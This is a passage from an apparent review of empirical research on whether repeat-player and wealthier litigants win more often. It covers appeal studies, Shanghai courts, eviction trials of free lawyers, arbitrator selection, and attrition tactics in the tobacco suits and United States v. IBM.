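The difference between 39% and 10% seemed to help separate the effect of experience from that of money. A rich party can hire good lawyers whether it is appealing a decision or defending it. But only the losing side can choose whether to appeal, and an experienced litigant should be better at choosing. The researchers therefore cautiously suggested that experience might matter more than wealth.

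Szmer and colleagues later cast doubt on this. They studied federal appeals from 1997 to 2002 and, for the first time in these courts, measured both the type of party and the quality of each side's lawyers. Their index combined the number of federal appeals that the lawyer arguing the case had worked on before, whether that lawyer had gone to one of 15 prestigious law schools, and the number of lawyers on the team. They gave less weight to each additional case or lawyer, because a lawyer probably learns less from the hundredth case than from the second.

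Stronger parties did hire better lawyers by this measure. On average, the lawyers who argued for the US government had worked on 57 earlier appeals, compared with 11 for those who argued for large corporations. A few very experienced government lawyers raised that average, but the medians, 19 and 5, were also far apart. The corporations' lawyers were more likely to have attended a prestigious law school (30%, compared with 24% of the government's lawyers).

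Almost none of the federal appeal judges the researchers interviewed knew the research on party capability, but many gave similar explanations for the government's success. One said that "the government's lawyers are simply better," and several said they trusted government lawyers to be candid about the weaknesses in their own case. Another expected a different result if government lawyers were compared with lawyers for major corporations. Many thought the government won mainly because it chose its appeals carefully. One judge gave the example of social security, where the government appealed only the awards it thought were outrageous.

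Szmer and colleagues analysed 4,736 votes by individual judges to see what remained after accounting for lawyers and politics. The table gives the change in the chance that a judge voted for the side that appealed. "Better lawyers" means a team whose advantage over its opponents was one standard deviation above average instead of one standard deviation below.

| Comparison | Change in the chance of a vote for the appellant |
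|---|---|
| Better lawyers, ignoring the type of party | +8 points |
| Better lawyers, with the type of party held constant | +4 points |
| Appellant is a local government instead of an individual, with lawyers held constant | +8 points |
| Opponent is the US government instead of a small business, with lawyers held constant | −11 points |

All four estimates also control for the politics of the judge, the panel, the circuit and the Supreme Court. About half of the apparent effect of better lawyers disappeared once the researchers accounted for stronger parties hiring them. But the type of party still mattered after they controlled for the lawyers, so good lawyers, at least as the index measures them, are only part of the explanation.

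The US government accounts for much of the remaining advantage. When Szmer and colleagues removed every case involving it, stronger appellants had no detectable advantage. A stronger opponent still reduced the appellant's chance of winning by 9 points, and better lawyers still raised it by 8. This is nearly the reverse of what the earlier study's argument about experience would predict. If experienced litigants gain mainly by choosing which cases to appeal, their advantage should appear when they appeal.

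The US government does fit that prediction. It brought a small share of the appeals and was the opponent in almost half of them. When it appealed, a typical judge's chance of voting for the appellant rose from about 40% to 77%. When someone appealed against it, the chance fell by only 8 percentage points. Accounting for lawyers barely changed either figure. The pattern in the older study, which placed the US government at the top of its scale, may therefore have come largely from one unusually selective litigant.

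Chen and colleagues studied 2,396 civil appeals that Taiwan's supreme court decided in 2008 and 2009. Individuals won 22% of the appeals they brought, while businesses and governments together won 33%. Anyone who appeals to this court must have a lawyer, but the other side need not. Among those defending a decision, 55% of individuals had no lawyer, compared with 39% of businesses and governments. This difference in representation did not fully explain the difference in results. The court also favoured the government when choosing which appeals to hear, which explains some of the rest.

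### Trial courts in Shanghai

Appeals are a small and unusual part of litigation. The parties have already been through a trial, and most people with little money or a weak case have dropped out by then. Studies of American trial courts in the 1970s found, as most studies of appeals do, that governments were the most successful, followed by businesses and then individuals. More detailed evidence comes from China.

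*Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead in Shanghai Courts?*, by He and Su, analyses 2,724 decisions by the city's lowest-level courts, mostly from 2008 and 2009. It treats every organisation as a repeat player and every individual as a one-shotter. Individuals who sued organisations won outright 19.5% of the time, compared with 43.1% for organisations that sued individuals. This 23.6 percentage point difference is more than four times the advantage of stronger parties in American state supreme courts.

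Companies' greater use of lawyers explained some of the gap. About a third of individual plaintiffs had a lawyer, compared with nearly three-quarters of companies. He and Su found a gap of 17.1 points when neither side had a lawyer and 12.3 points when both did.

But the cases that organisations bring are very different from the cases that they defend. A company often sues over an unpaid bill, which is easy to prove. A patient who sues a hospital has to prove that the doctor was negligent, while the hospital holds the records. Appeal courts tend to affirm the original decision whichever side appeals, but trial courts have no comparable baseline. Individuals who sued other individuals won outright 55% of the time, more often than organisations that sued individuals. Being an organisation is unlikely to make it harder to beat an individual, so the gap probably reflects differences in the cases.

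He and Su dealt with this by holding the type of dispute and legal representation constant in a statistical model. The results were less favourable to party capability theory. Ordinary companies no longer had a reliable advantage when they sued, but still had a moderate one when they were sued. Governments and government-owned firms kept a very large advantage. When they sued, their odds of a better result were about seven times those of an ordinary individual. Farmers, many of whom were probably migrant workers, still did worse than other individuals.

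Before any adjustment, the government won 95% of the 232 administrative cases, in which people or companies challenge official decisions, and state-owned companies won outright in 86% of their suits against other companies. The researchers, He and Su, doubt that better litigation could produce such high win rates. Local governments control judges' appointments and promotions, and ministries draft and interpret many of the rules that apply to state-owned industries. Rich parties may also use money and connections corruptly outside the courtroom, so their success might not reflect any skill in presenting a case. The sample is also limited, because the courts chose which decisions to publish and the researchers deliberately took more cases from some areas of law than others.

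### Debt collection and default judgments

Debt cases are probably the clearest example of the situation Galanter described, in which a repeat player sues one person after another. In Shanghai, plaintiffs won outright in 60% of contract debt cases and lost outright in only 9%. Xin He and Yang Su think plaintiffs won mostly because their claims were good, since a business usually sues a customer only after everything else has failed.

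A further difficulty is that plaintiffs in American debt suits can win without proving their case. A lender, or a company that has bought old debts cheaply, files a short complaint. If the borrower doesn't answer in time, the court can usually enter a default judgment without a trial, which gives the plaintiff the same legal right to collect as a judgment after trial.

Default judgments can raise a repeat player's win rate. Suppose a debt buyer files 1,000 suits. In 700 of them the borrower never answers, and the debt buyer wins by default. It settles or drops another 200. The remaining 100 borrowers fight, and the debt buyer beats 60 of them. It has then won 760 of 800 judgments, or 95%, but only 60% of the cases that borrowers fought to judgment.

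Neither percentage shows how many borrowers owed the money. Suppose 150 of the 700 silent borrowers had a complete defence, perhaps because they had already paid or the deadline for suing had passed. If they had answered and won, the debt buyer's win rate would have been 76% instead of 95%. The judgment looks the same whether a borrower stayed silent because a day in court would have cost them a day's wages, which is close to attrition, because they never received the papers, or because they thought they had no defence.

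A debt buyer benefits greatly from being a repeat player, even if its lawyers are mediocre. It can reuse one complaint a thousand times, so a claim for a few hundred dollars is worth filing. A borrower with the same amount at stake has to learn the procedure from the beginning. This fits Galanter's account well, but a high win rate alone cannot prove it, because a lender filing its first suit would also win by default if the borrower didn't answer.

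Appeal studies miss nearly all of this, because a borrower who never answered the complaint is unlikely to appeal. Creditors' 9.4-point advantage in state supreme courts therefore comes from the few cases that both sides fought to the end. It could be much smaller than their advantage in ordinary courts, but it could also be a fairer measure of how much their resources help once both sides are fighting.

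### What the type of party can stand for

All of these studies use the type of party as a substitute for its wealth and experience. This is a reasonable rough measure of experience. *Do the Haves Come Out Ahead over Time* checked 30 appeals from 1988 that involved an individual, and found that none of the individuals had appeared in the federal courts of appeals in the previous five years. In a sample of 50 appeals involving businesses, 24 of the businesses had. By this test, almost all individuals were one-shotters in these courts, but so were about half the businesses, so a study that treats every business as a repeat player is combining experienced litigants with one-shotters.

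The categories also obscure who is really litigating. In Wheeler and colleagues' data, a driver whose insurance company ran the defence could count as an individual, so a pedestrian's suit against that driver would appear as one individual against another. Such mistakes mix strong parties with weak ones, which tends to make the gap look smaller. That may be why the gap was larger between landlords and tenants, whose roles are clear, than between businesses and individuals in general.

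Differences in the merits of cases can also make the gap look larger. Governments face many hopeless criminal appeals, and lenders bring many claims that are plainly good. If researchers cannot measure the merits, some of the effect of the merits will look like an effect of wealth or experience. Controlling for the area of law helps, as it did in Shanghai, but two debt cases can still differ in whether the borrower owes the money.

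Even when the advantage is real, knowing the type of party doesn't show whether it comes from experience or from money, which was Lempert's question. Szmer and colleagues' index came closer to an answer because it measured lawyers' experience separately. When they split the index into its parts, the lawyer's earlier appeals did not predict the result in the main analysis, but team size and law school prestige did. Money can buy a large team, so this is slight evidence against the view that experience is what matters. But the finding concerns the lawyer's experience, not the client's, and Szmer and colleagues urged later researchers to measure the client's experience and resources directly.

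## Does a lawyer or experience change the result when the merits are equal?

The studies of appeals could not measure how strong each party's case was, but researchers don't need to if they assign lawyers at random. Suppose 200 tenants facing eviction ask a legal aid office for help, and 60 of them have a valid defence. If a lottery gives half of the 200 a lawyer, each group will contain about 30 tenants with a valid defence, even if nobody knows which tenants they are. The groups will also be about equally poor, organised and determined. If the tenants with lawyers then do much better, stronger cases are unlikely to be the reason.

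Most of these experiments concern evictions, where a landlord who is often in court sues a tenant who rarely is. Legal aid offices usually have far more applicants than lawyers, so a lottery is also a fair way to choose whom to help.

### The Manhattan experiment

*The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues, 2001) reports an experiment with tenants who had been sued for unpaid rent and were recruited from the queue at Manhattan's housing court in 1993 and 1994. A legal aid lawyer interviewed each tenant to check that they faced eviction and that a lawyer could help, and only then opened the envelope with the tenant's group assignment, so the lawyer could not steer the best cases into one group. Of the 268 tenants, 134 were supposed to get a volunteer lawyer, and the other 134 went back to their places in the queue. The same three judges heard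 both groups' cases without knowing who was in the study.

Only 75 of the 134 tenants (56%) got a lawyer. The programme had at first marked some cases as needing only advice or a paralegal's help, and it served those tenants inconsistently. Five tenants in the other group found lawyers on their own. The table compares the full groups because dropping the tenants who never got a lawyer could have made the groups unequal.

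| Outcome | Assigned a lawyer | Not assigned a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant defaulted or failed to appear | 16% | 28% |
| Judgment against the tenant | 32% | 52% |
| Someone filed a motion after judgment | 13% | 29% |
| Average time to the end of the case | 111 days | 82 days |

The study's best-known figures are that 22% of tenants with lawyers had final judgments against them, compared with 51% of tenants without. These figures appear to group tenants by whether they actually had a lawyer rather than by the lottery, so the two groups may not have had equally good cases. A safer estimate uses the lottery assignment, which raised the share of tenants with a lawyer by 52 percentage points and lowered the share with judgments against them by 20 points. If the assignment helped only the tenants who got a lawyer because of it, a lawyer reduced their chance of a judgment by 20 / 0.52, or about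 38 points. This estimate is too high if some of the other tenants received useful advice. Seron and colleagues made a similar adjustment and also found larger effects than the simple comparison gives.

The volunteers mostly came from corporate law firms, and few handled more than one or two of these cases. But legal aid lawyers who knew the housing court helped them at every stage, so the experiment doesn't show what an inexperienced lawyer could do alone. The judges had a reputation for helping tenants without lawyers, so the volunteers may have made less difference there than they would have elsewhere. But the programme chose cases in which it expected a lawyer to help, so the effect might be smaller for an ordinary tenant. The court records did not show whether tenants eventually left their homes, or whether landlords made the repairs they had promised.

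### Two Massachusetts trials that disagree

*How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) reports a trial in a specialist housing court in Massachusetts, where an offer of a lawyer made no detectable difference. *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (2013), by the same researchers, reports a large effect in a nearby district court.

In both trials, tenants first got some instruction, usually at a clinic where staff helped them fill in their answers and discovery requests. A lottery then decided who was offered a legal aid lawyer for the whole case. In the district court, nearly all the other tenants had to manage alone. In the housing court, the legal aid office referred the other tenants to a "lawyer for the day," who could help them negotiate on the day of a hearing but would not file motions or speak to the judge for them.

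| | Housing court, offered a lawyer | Housing court, referred to a lawyer for the day | District court, offered a lawyer | District court, clinic only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tenants | 85 | 99 | 76 | 53 |
| Landlord got the home back | 67% | 66% | 34% | 62% |
| Average saving to the tenant, in months of rent | 1.8 | 1.6 | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| Tenant demanded a jury | 18% | 9% | 81% | 74% |
| Tenant's motions before judgment, per case | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.4 | 0.81 |

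In the housing court, tenants offered full representation received about 12.4 hours of a lawyer's time on average, compared with at most 1.7 hours for the others, but the extra time made no visible difference. The lawyer for the day may have helped as much as a full lawyer, but then one might expect both groups to have done as well as the represented tenants in the district court. Instead, they did about as badly as the district court tenants who had only been to a clinic. Also, only 57% of the comparison group whose cases reached the housing court used the lawyer for the day.

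The housing court tenants may have had weaker cases. The district court's legal aid office entered only cases it thought a lawyer could turn from losses into wins, while the housing court's office did little screening. Greiner and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the results, because a lawyer should still have helped some of the housing court tenants. But the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. By their widest estimate, the offer of a lawyer could have lowered the landlord's chance of getting the home back by 9 percentage points, or raised it by 7.

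The housing court also left lawyers less to do. Before almost any matter reached the judge, a court employee called a housing specialist held a mediation session, and could investigate the facts, propose terms and predict how the judge would rule. If that failed, the judge pressed the parties to settle. Only 7 of the 137 cases that went to court had a hearing with evidence. Court procedure may also explain the results of an older experiment by Stapleton and Teitelbaum in two juvenile courts, which Greiner and colleagues describe. Offering young people a lawyer cut the share found delinquent from 56% to 40% in one court but had no discernible effect in the other. Stapleton and Teitelbaum attributed the lack of effect to informal procedures that let judges discourage lawyers from insisting on their clients' rights.

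Landlords were also more likely to have lawyers in the district court (about 90%) than in the housing court (roughly 60%), so tenants in the housing court may have had less need of a lawyer.

The last two rows of the table suggest another explanation. Lawyers in the district court filed motions and maintained the threat of a jury trial, while those in the housing court avoided making trouble for the landlord or the judge. Tenants without lawyers in the district court demanded juries almost as often, but with little benefit. Greiner and colleagues suggest that the threat is more believable when a lawyer makes it. This fits the economists' view that an expensive demand works only if the opponent expects the person making it to follow through. The lawyers may therefore have won partly by making eviction expensive, and not only by showing that their clients were right. Greiner and colleagues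 call these comparisons speculative, because the lottery did not decide which court a tenant went to.

### New York's free lawyers and the Memphis trial

New York City began offering free lawyers to poor tenants a few zip codes at a time, and made this a legal right in 2017. Cassidy and Currie (2022), in *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court*, used the staggered start in place of random assignment. They compared cases from the same zip code before and after the programme arrived, using 727,703 eviction cases filed between January 2016 and June 2019.

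The programme raised the share of tenants with lawyers by 8 percentage points and lowered the share of cases in which the landlord won possession by 3.1 points. If the extra lawyers caused the whole change, each tenant who got one because of the programme became about 38.5 points less likely to lose possession in court and 38.1 points less likely to face an eviction warrant. The first figure is very close to the estimate from Manhattan, although the cases and measures were not identical.

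The evidence on whether lawyers helped tenants stay in their homes is weaker. City marshals carry out only about a quarter of eviction warrants, since many tenants pay or leave first. Cassidy and Currie estimated that having a lawyer reduced evictions by marshals by 6.7 percentage points, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. In poorer neighbourhoods, they found a clear reduction of 14.7 points.

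The comparison would be biased if landlords brought stronger cases once they expected to face lawyers, but Cassidy and Currie found little sign that the mix of cases had changed. Their results were similar when they compared only cases from the same address before and after the programme began.

The largest randomised trial of the group was in Memphis, Tennessee, where the law favours landlords and only 5% of tenants in eviction cases have lawyers. *Legal Assistance for Evictions* (Caspi and Rafkin, 2024) compared 307 tenants who were offered lawyers with 833 who received only a little information about their rights. Having a lawyer reduced the chance of an eviction judgment within 180 days by 22.5 percentage points, from 61%, and roughly halved the average judgment debt, reducing it by $1,196.

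But when the trial began, Memphis also had an emergency fund that paid tenants' overdue rent, and lawyers helped their clients get money from it. The fund closed in January 2023, partway through the trial. While it was open, lawyers reduced judgments at 180 days by about 37 points. After it closed, the estimated reduction was 8 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Lawyers could still prevent a judgment in the first 30 days, but most of that benefit disappeared by six months.

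The closure was not random, so something else could have changed at the same time. Caspi and Rafkin looked for other changes and found none that explained the drop. They also cite research showing that rental assistance without a lawyer has little effect on evictions, so the combination of the two may be what worked. In a 2026 interview for Proof Over Precedent's *How Lawyers and Rental Assistance Impact Eviction Cases*, one of them suggested that cash may not help unless someone makes sure it reaches the landlord.

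Two other completed trials should add to this evidence. *Legal Aid in the Eviction Context*, registered in October 2025, offered free lawyers to tenants in two parts of Tulsa, Oklahoma. *Testing Unbundled Legal Services in Housing Court* was a 2021 pilot of limited legal help in Albuquerque, New Mexico.

### A fairer decision or a later one

If two groups of tenants have equally good cases and judges rule against 52% of one and 32% of the other, the court must be deciding some cases wrongly in at least one group. For about one tenant in five, the result depended on the lottery for lawyers. But the experiment doesn't show which group's results were closer to what the tenants deserved. Tenants without lawyers may have lost cases they should have won, or lawyers may have helped tenants who owed the rent avoid losing.

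Some of what lawyers do makes the result follow the merits more closely. The legal aid lawyers in Manhattan told Seron and colleagues that they worked out how much rent the tenant owed and got reductions where the landlord had not made repairs. Tenants with a lawyer were also less likely to lose by not turning up. But the lawyers also persuaded the welfare agency to pay arrears, as the Memphis lawyers did with the emergency fund. This can save a home and get the landlord paid, but it does not mean the landlord's claim was wrong.

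Other tactics mainly delay the case. In the Massachusetts courts, a tenant who sent the landlord a discovery request early enough automatically postponed the trial by two weeks. Cases took 29 days longer in the Manhattan group with lawyers, and in Cassidy and Currie's study a lawyer added almost three months to the time before judgment. A tenant who owes rent may badly need those months to find somewhere else to live, but the landlord may go unpaid in the meantime. *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections* (Collinson, Humphries and colleagues, 2024) found that New York's programme also raised advertised rents by $22 to $38 a month, so other tenants may bear part of the cost.

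Greiner and Pattanayak randomly offered legal help to people in Massachusetts unemployment benefit appeals, and found that the offer slowed the appeals without detectably improving their chance of winning. For someone waiting for a first payment, the delay could make legal help worse than none.

Delay probably does not explain all of the New York results. Cassidy and Currie followed each case for at least 19 months, and 95% of the cases that ended in a judgment had reached it within 199 days, so most of the missing judgments were probably not just late. Delay is a much better explanation for the results in Memphis after the fund closed.

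To test whether lawyers mainly make decisions fairer or mainly delay them, researchers could ask independent housing lawyers to grade each tenant's defence before the lottery. If lawyers mainly make decisions fairer, they should help tenants with good defences a great deal and tenants with no defence very little. If they mainly cause delay, both groups should benefit for a few months and then lose as often as before. The researchers would also need to compare the final payments with the rent actually owed, and to follow the tenants for a year or two, including those who moved out without a court order. Caspi and Rafkin tried to measure such moves with a survey and found no clear effect, but only 39% of the tenants they contacted responded.

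Tenants may also value a lawyer for reasons unrelated to the judgment. After the Memphis fund closed, 42% of applicants preferred a lawyer to $1,000 in cash, although their average income was about $1,400 a month and a lawyer cost the programme at most $325. The most common reason they gave was that a lawyer would reduce their stress.

None of these trials compares experienced lawyers with new ones. *The Luck of the Draw* (Abrams and Yoon, 2007) does so using felony cases in Las Vegas, which the public defender's office assigned to its lawyers more or less at random. Clients of a defender with ten years' experience spent 17% less time in prison on average than clients of one in the first year. This is better evidence for the value of experience than the appeal studies, because the clients' cases were equally strong on average and the lawyers worked for the same office. However, it covers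 only the lawyer's experience, not the client's.

### When a repeat player helps choose the decider

In arbitration, unlike in court, the parties usually help choose who decides the case. The organisation that runs the arbitration typically sends both sides a list of arbitrators, and each side strikes out some and ranks the rest. A company that has been through this many times knows how the people on the list tend to rule, while a worker or customer may recognise none of them.

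An invented example shows how much this knowledge can matter. Of ten arbitrators on a list, five tend to favour companies and five tend to favour customers, and each side may strike four. If both sides know the arbitrators, one of each kind will be left. If only the company knows them, it strikes four who favour customers, and the customer strikes four at random. On average, three company-friendly arbitrators remain, while the last customer-friendly one has only a 60% chance of remaining, so the company has a large advantage before anyone looks at the evidence.

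The arbitrators also have a reason to care about repeat business, since a company may be able to choose them again and a dismissed worker probably never will. Even if arbitrators are honest, those who already agree with companies will hear more cases if companies keep choosing them.

*Employment Arbitration* (Bingham, 1997) was among the first studies to measure the repeat-player effect. In a sample of 270 awards from the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large provider, workers won about 70% of cases against employers who appeared once and 16% against employers who appeared more than once. Few of the employers were repeat players. Bingham's later work also found that many of the repeat players' cases rested on a personnel handbook, whereas other claimants often relied on individually negotiated contracts. A manager with a written promise of severance pay probably has a better case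 than a worker who relies on general language in a handbook.

*An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (Colvin, 2011) covered more cases because California had begun to require arbitration providers to publish their results. In 1,213 AAA awards, workers won 31.6% of the time against employers with only one case and 16.9% against employers with several. When the same employer and arbitrator met in more than one case, workers won 12.0% of the time, compared with 23.4% in all other cases.

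The gap between employers with one case and those with several could have little to do with arbitrators. Large employers can afford better lawyers and may settle their weak cases. Some also have internal complaint procedures that correct the worst mistakes before a worker reaches arbitration. The gap for repeated pairings of the same employer and arbitrator is more suspicious, but it also partly reflects the employer's size, because an employer with a hundred cases is more likely to meet the same arbitrator twice than an employer with two.

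Colvin and Gough (2015), in *Individual Employment Rights Arbitration in the United States*, controlled for the employer's number of cases in a statistical model of 2,802 awards. Employers still did better with an arbitrator they had already used. A worker had about a 17.9% chance of winning when the employer first met the arbitrator, and 4.5% after they had met in 25 cases. Employer size alone is therefore a less likely explanation. Employers could be choosing favourable arbitrators or learning which arguments each arbitrator likes, or arbitrators could come to favour employers who use them regularly. The cases could also differ in merit in ways the model didn't measure.

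*Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2018) isolates the choice of arbitrator by studying about 9,000 disputes between investors and brokerage firms in which a computer generated the lists of candidates at random. Some arbitrators consistently awarded investors more than others did. The industry-friendly arbitrators were 40% more likely to be selected than the investor-friendly ones. Because the lists were random, both groups should have been selected equally often if neither side had an advantage in choosing.

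Better cases cannot easily explain this, because the strength of a firm's case has no effect on which names the computer puts on the list. The advantage comes from knowing the arbitrators, and Egan, Matvos and Seru found that better-informed investors also got more favourable ones. They also use an economic model to argue that competition for appointments gives every arbitrator a reason to favour the industry. If so, comparing arbitrators would understate the harm to investors, because even the most investor-friendly arbitrator would be more generous if firms had no say in the choice.

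## Is complexity used to exhaust opponents, and does it work?

The evidence on attrition comes from the records of a few very large cases and from surveys of lawyers, because researchers cannot randomly assign plaintiffs an opponent who sets out to exhaust them. A rich party can exhaust a poorer one by suing it, as in suits meant to silence critics, but in the best-documented example the rich party was the defendant.

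### Eight suits against the cigarette companies

In 1983 three New Jersey law firms agreed to sue cigarette companies on behalf of smokers with lung cancer. They filed eight suits on contingent fees and paid all the expenses themselves. The firms had some of a repeat player's advantages because they had eight similar cases against the same opponents. One family they represented later said that the firms never expected a single verdict to cover their costs, but hoped that settlements would follow once they had won a case. The companies refused to settle. In 1988 the general counsel of Philip Morris said that the manufacturers had paid nothing in settlements in almost 200 suits over five and a half years.

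The costs are known from two rulings on whether the smokers' lawyers could quit. Lechner (1993), a federal trial judge, ruled in *Haines v. Liggett Group, Inc*, and Stern (1993) wrote a New Jersey appeal court's opinion in *Smith v. RJ Reynolds Tobacco Co*. By late 1992 the firms had spent about $1.2 million on expenses and more than $5 million worth of lawyers' and paralegals' time. The companies had questioned witnesses under oath for 292 days, and the smokers' lawyers had done so for 107. The firms estimated that each of these days took another day and a half of preparation, for a total of about 1,000 working days, or four years. The firms had a reason to make the burden look heavy, but Stern treated these facts as uncontested.

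A company accused of causing an illness over decades has good reason to question relatives and doctors, so long questioning doesn't prove that the companies wanted to exhaust anyone. In the Smith case, lawyers had already questioned 22 people who knew the smoker, and the companies planned at least ten more depositions. It is harder to explain why they questioned one of the smokers' experts, Jeffrey Harris, for 22 days and then wanted to question him again.

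*Cipollone v. Liggett Group* went furthest. The parties filed over 100 motions, the trial took four months, and the arguments after the trial took up almost half of the case's ten years. The smoker's lawyers estimated that the trial and the preparation just before it cost them more than $500,000 in expenses and about $2 million in time. The later stages added $150,000 in expenses and $900,000 in time. In 1988 the jury awarded $400,000 to the smoker's husband for his own losses, but nothing to her estate, because it found her 80% responsible for her illness. According to a *Time* article that Lechner cites, this was still the first of more than 300 suits since 1954 in which a court held a cigarette company even partly liable. An appeals court then ordered a new trial, and in November 1992 the couple's son dropped the case.

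The lawyers would have lost heavily even if the verdict had stood. The fee agreement in the Smith case let them recover their expenses first, then take a third of the next $250,000 and smaller shares above that. Their expenses were $650,000, so the $400,000 verdict would have left nothing for a fee or for the client. Counting their time, the lawyers would have lost more than $3 million.

### What the Reynolds lawyer wrote

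In April 1988 J. Michael Jordan, an outside lawyer for the cigarette company R.J. Reynolds, wrote a memo about suits that plaintiffs in California were dropping. He said the company's aggressive approach to depositions and discovery had made these cases very expensive for plaintiffs' lawyers, especially those who practised alone. Paraphrasing General Patton, he wrote that Reynolds had won "by making that other son of a bitch spend all his" money, rather than by spending all its own. Both Lechner and Stern quote the memo.

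Jordan's memo is unusually direct evidence of intent but weaker evidence that the tactic worked. In the fuller text in SourceWatch's *R.J. Reynolds Son-of-a-Bitch memo*, Jordan gives two reasons for the dismissals, and the cost of discovery is the second. The first is a ruling by California's supreme court that a new limit on shared liability did not apply to older cases. The ruling let lawyers for people with asbestos injuries collect a whole judgment from any solvent asbestos company, so they no longer needed a cigarette company to pay part of it. Some might have dropped the cigarette companies even if discovery had been cheap. The memo also concerns California, whereas the Smith case was in New Jersey, and the companies sued there, including Reynolds, denied using delaying tactics.

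### When the lawyers asked to leave

Susan Haines sued in 1984 over the death of a smoker named Peter Rossi. In November 1992 her law firm, Budd Larner, asked the court to let it withdraw because finishing the case would probably cost more than it could bring in. The firm expected a trial like Cipollone's. The companies took no position on the request.

Haines objected that her lawyers were asking the wrong question. She wanted the judge to limit the companies' discovery and their experts, of whom they had named 26, rather than make the firm match the companies' spending. Otherwise, she argued, the plaintiff in a "battle of attrition" would always run out of resources first.

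Lechner refused to let the firm withdraw, but he put no limit on what the companies could demand from it. He wrote that if Jordan's memo reflected the companies' attitude, that attitude was "intolerable" and contrary to the purpose of the federal rules. But he was not convinced that the case would be as expensive as Cipollone, since the earlier suits had already produced much of the evidence and settled some of the legal questions. The firm had not said what it had spent on Haines's case alone, and it had accepted the risk of losing money when it agreed to a contingent fee. Also, nobody else would take the case, even though the firm had offered to give up any claim to its past expenses.

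In the Smith case, a state judge had allowed the lawyers to withdraw. Stern's court reversed that decision in August 1993 and told the judge to reconsider, using evidence about this case rather than all eight cases together. The firms could withdraw if they showed that the likely damages, multiplied by the chance of winning them, were substantially less than the cost of the remaining work. What they had already spent would not count.

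The two courts disagreed about which rule would do more to encourage attrition. Stern quoted Charles Wolfram, a law professor whose evidence the firms had submitted, who argued that if lawyers could never leave a case, they would refuse new kinds of claim and defendants would have even more reason to run up costs. Lechner thought the fees from successful cases would keep attracting lawyers, and pointed out that Budd Larner had taken these cases when every earlier one had failed. He feared that if lawyers could leave whenever a case became unprofitable, contingent fees would no longer give poor people access to the courts. Both worries seem reasonable. The failed search for new lawyers suggests the expected cost was already keeping lawyers away, whatever the rule about leaving.

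It is hard to tell whether the results departed from the merits. By January 1993 the plaintiffs in at least five of the eight suits had given up, and no court had reached a final decision on the merits in any of the cases Budd Larner and its partners had brought. But the claims had also weakened. In June 1992 the US Supreme Court had ruled in Cipollone that federal law blocked some claims about inadequate warnings after 1969, and the Cipollone jury had already rejected the claims of fraud and conspiracy. Even a lawyer with unlimited money might have dropped some of these suits.

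Some of the delay also came from real legal questions, and a well-founded motion can wear down an opponent too. The companies asked the courts to remove one of the three firms because a partner had previously represented a cigarette company. A judge did so in Haines's case, so the objection was hardly frivolous. But arguments over the objection and the effect of federal law held up the Smith case for years. Doris Smith died in August 1990, 22 days after the judge had allowed her lawyers to record her testimony.

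In *Punishing Tobacco Industry Misconduct*, Guardino and Daynard argue that the industry knowingly used its wealth to make it very hard for smokers to find lawyers and nearly impossible for those lawyers to continue. Both campaigned against the industry, and Daynard had led the search for someone to take over Haines's case. The evidence on intent and cost supports them. But they were writing about later cases in which juries had awarded smokers large punitive damages, so the strategy did not protect the companies forever.

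### United States v. IBM

Attrition should be much harder against an opponent that cannot run out of money. In January 1969 the US Department of Justice, the most frequent litigant in the federal courts, accused IBM of unlawfully protecting a monopoly in general-purpose computers and asked the court to break the company up. The case lasted almost 13 years, about six of them in trial. Wu (2020), in *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow*, reports that the government's presentation filled 104,000 pages of transcript, and that IBM called 856 witnesses and cited 12,280 exhibits. The government dropped the case in January 1982, after both sides had finished presenting evidence but before the judge decided the case.

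William Baxter, the head of the department's antitrust division, had spent months reviewing the case. According to an appeal court opinion, Meskill (1982), in *In Re International Business Machines Corporation*, Baxter saw little chance of victory. He thought the government would probably lose on appeal even if it won the trial, because of a 1979 ruling in a case against Kodak, and he doubted that the court could order a useful remedy. The case was formally dismissed as "without merit." According to the Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum on the 1969 Case* (1995), Baxter accepted that IBM might have a monopoly, but said it had gained its large market share legally and that the evidence of unlawful practices since then was "very, very weak."

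None of this means that IBM had worn the government down, but a case can weaken as it drags on even when money isn't short. Meskill noted that the parties had been through four changes of administration and dozens of new lawyers, and that many of the computers in dispute were by then out of date. A break-up designed for the computer market of 1969 would presumably have been less useful in 1982.

There is some evidence that IBM made the case harder. Control Data, a rival that was also suing IBM, had built a large database of IBM's alleged misconduct and was cooperating with the government. In 1973 IBM settled with Control Data, obtained the database as part of the deal and immediately destroyed it. Wu says this set back the government's discovery. IBM's hundreds of witnesses also lengthened the trial, although a company facing a break-up would want to defend itself thoroughly even if it hoped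 for a quick decision.

The government did at least as much to prolong the case. By the time the trial began, more than half of the practices the government attacked involved products that had not existed in 1969, according to Truth on the Market's *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past* (2020). One government witness testified for more than six months. The judge, David Edelstein, seemingly set no limit on the number of witnesses, and lawyers spent some days in court reading old depositions aloud. Even Wu, who thinks the suit did a lot of good, finds it almost impossible to defend how the department and the judge managed it.

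IBM also had reasons to want a short case. *System Error*, an article in a journal of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, points out that delay cost IBM money and restricted what it could do. According to Wu, IBM's lawyers decided what executives could say in meetings and stopped its engineers from buying competitors' machines to study. He also argues that the suit pushed IBM to sell software separately from its computers, which helped create an independent software industry. If so, the government got some of what it wanted without winning. But IBM also had a reason to delay, since it stayed in one piece while the case went on. These accounts contain no evidence as direct as Jordan's memo.

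Judge Edelstein kept the case going for its last few months and publicly criticised the decision to drop it. When he learned that Baxter had once advised IBM in a related private suit, he questioned whether Baxter should have been involved, though the department's ethics office found no reason to disqualify Baxter. Meanwhile IBM had to keep storing billions of pages that neither side wanted, at a cost of about $100,000 a week. Meskill's court ordered Edelstein to stop, finding that he had abused his power by continuing a suit that both sides wanted to end.

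Attrition is a poor explanation for the outcome, given Baxter's view of the evidence. But Edelstein never ruled, so nobody knows whether the government would have won at trial.

### What discovery costs in ordinary cases

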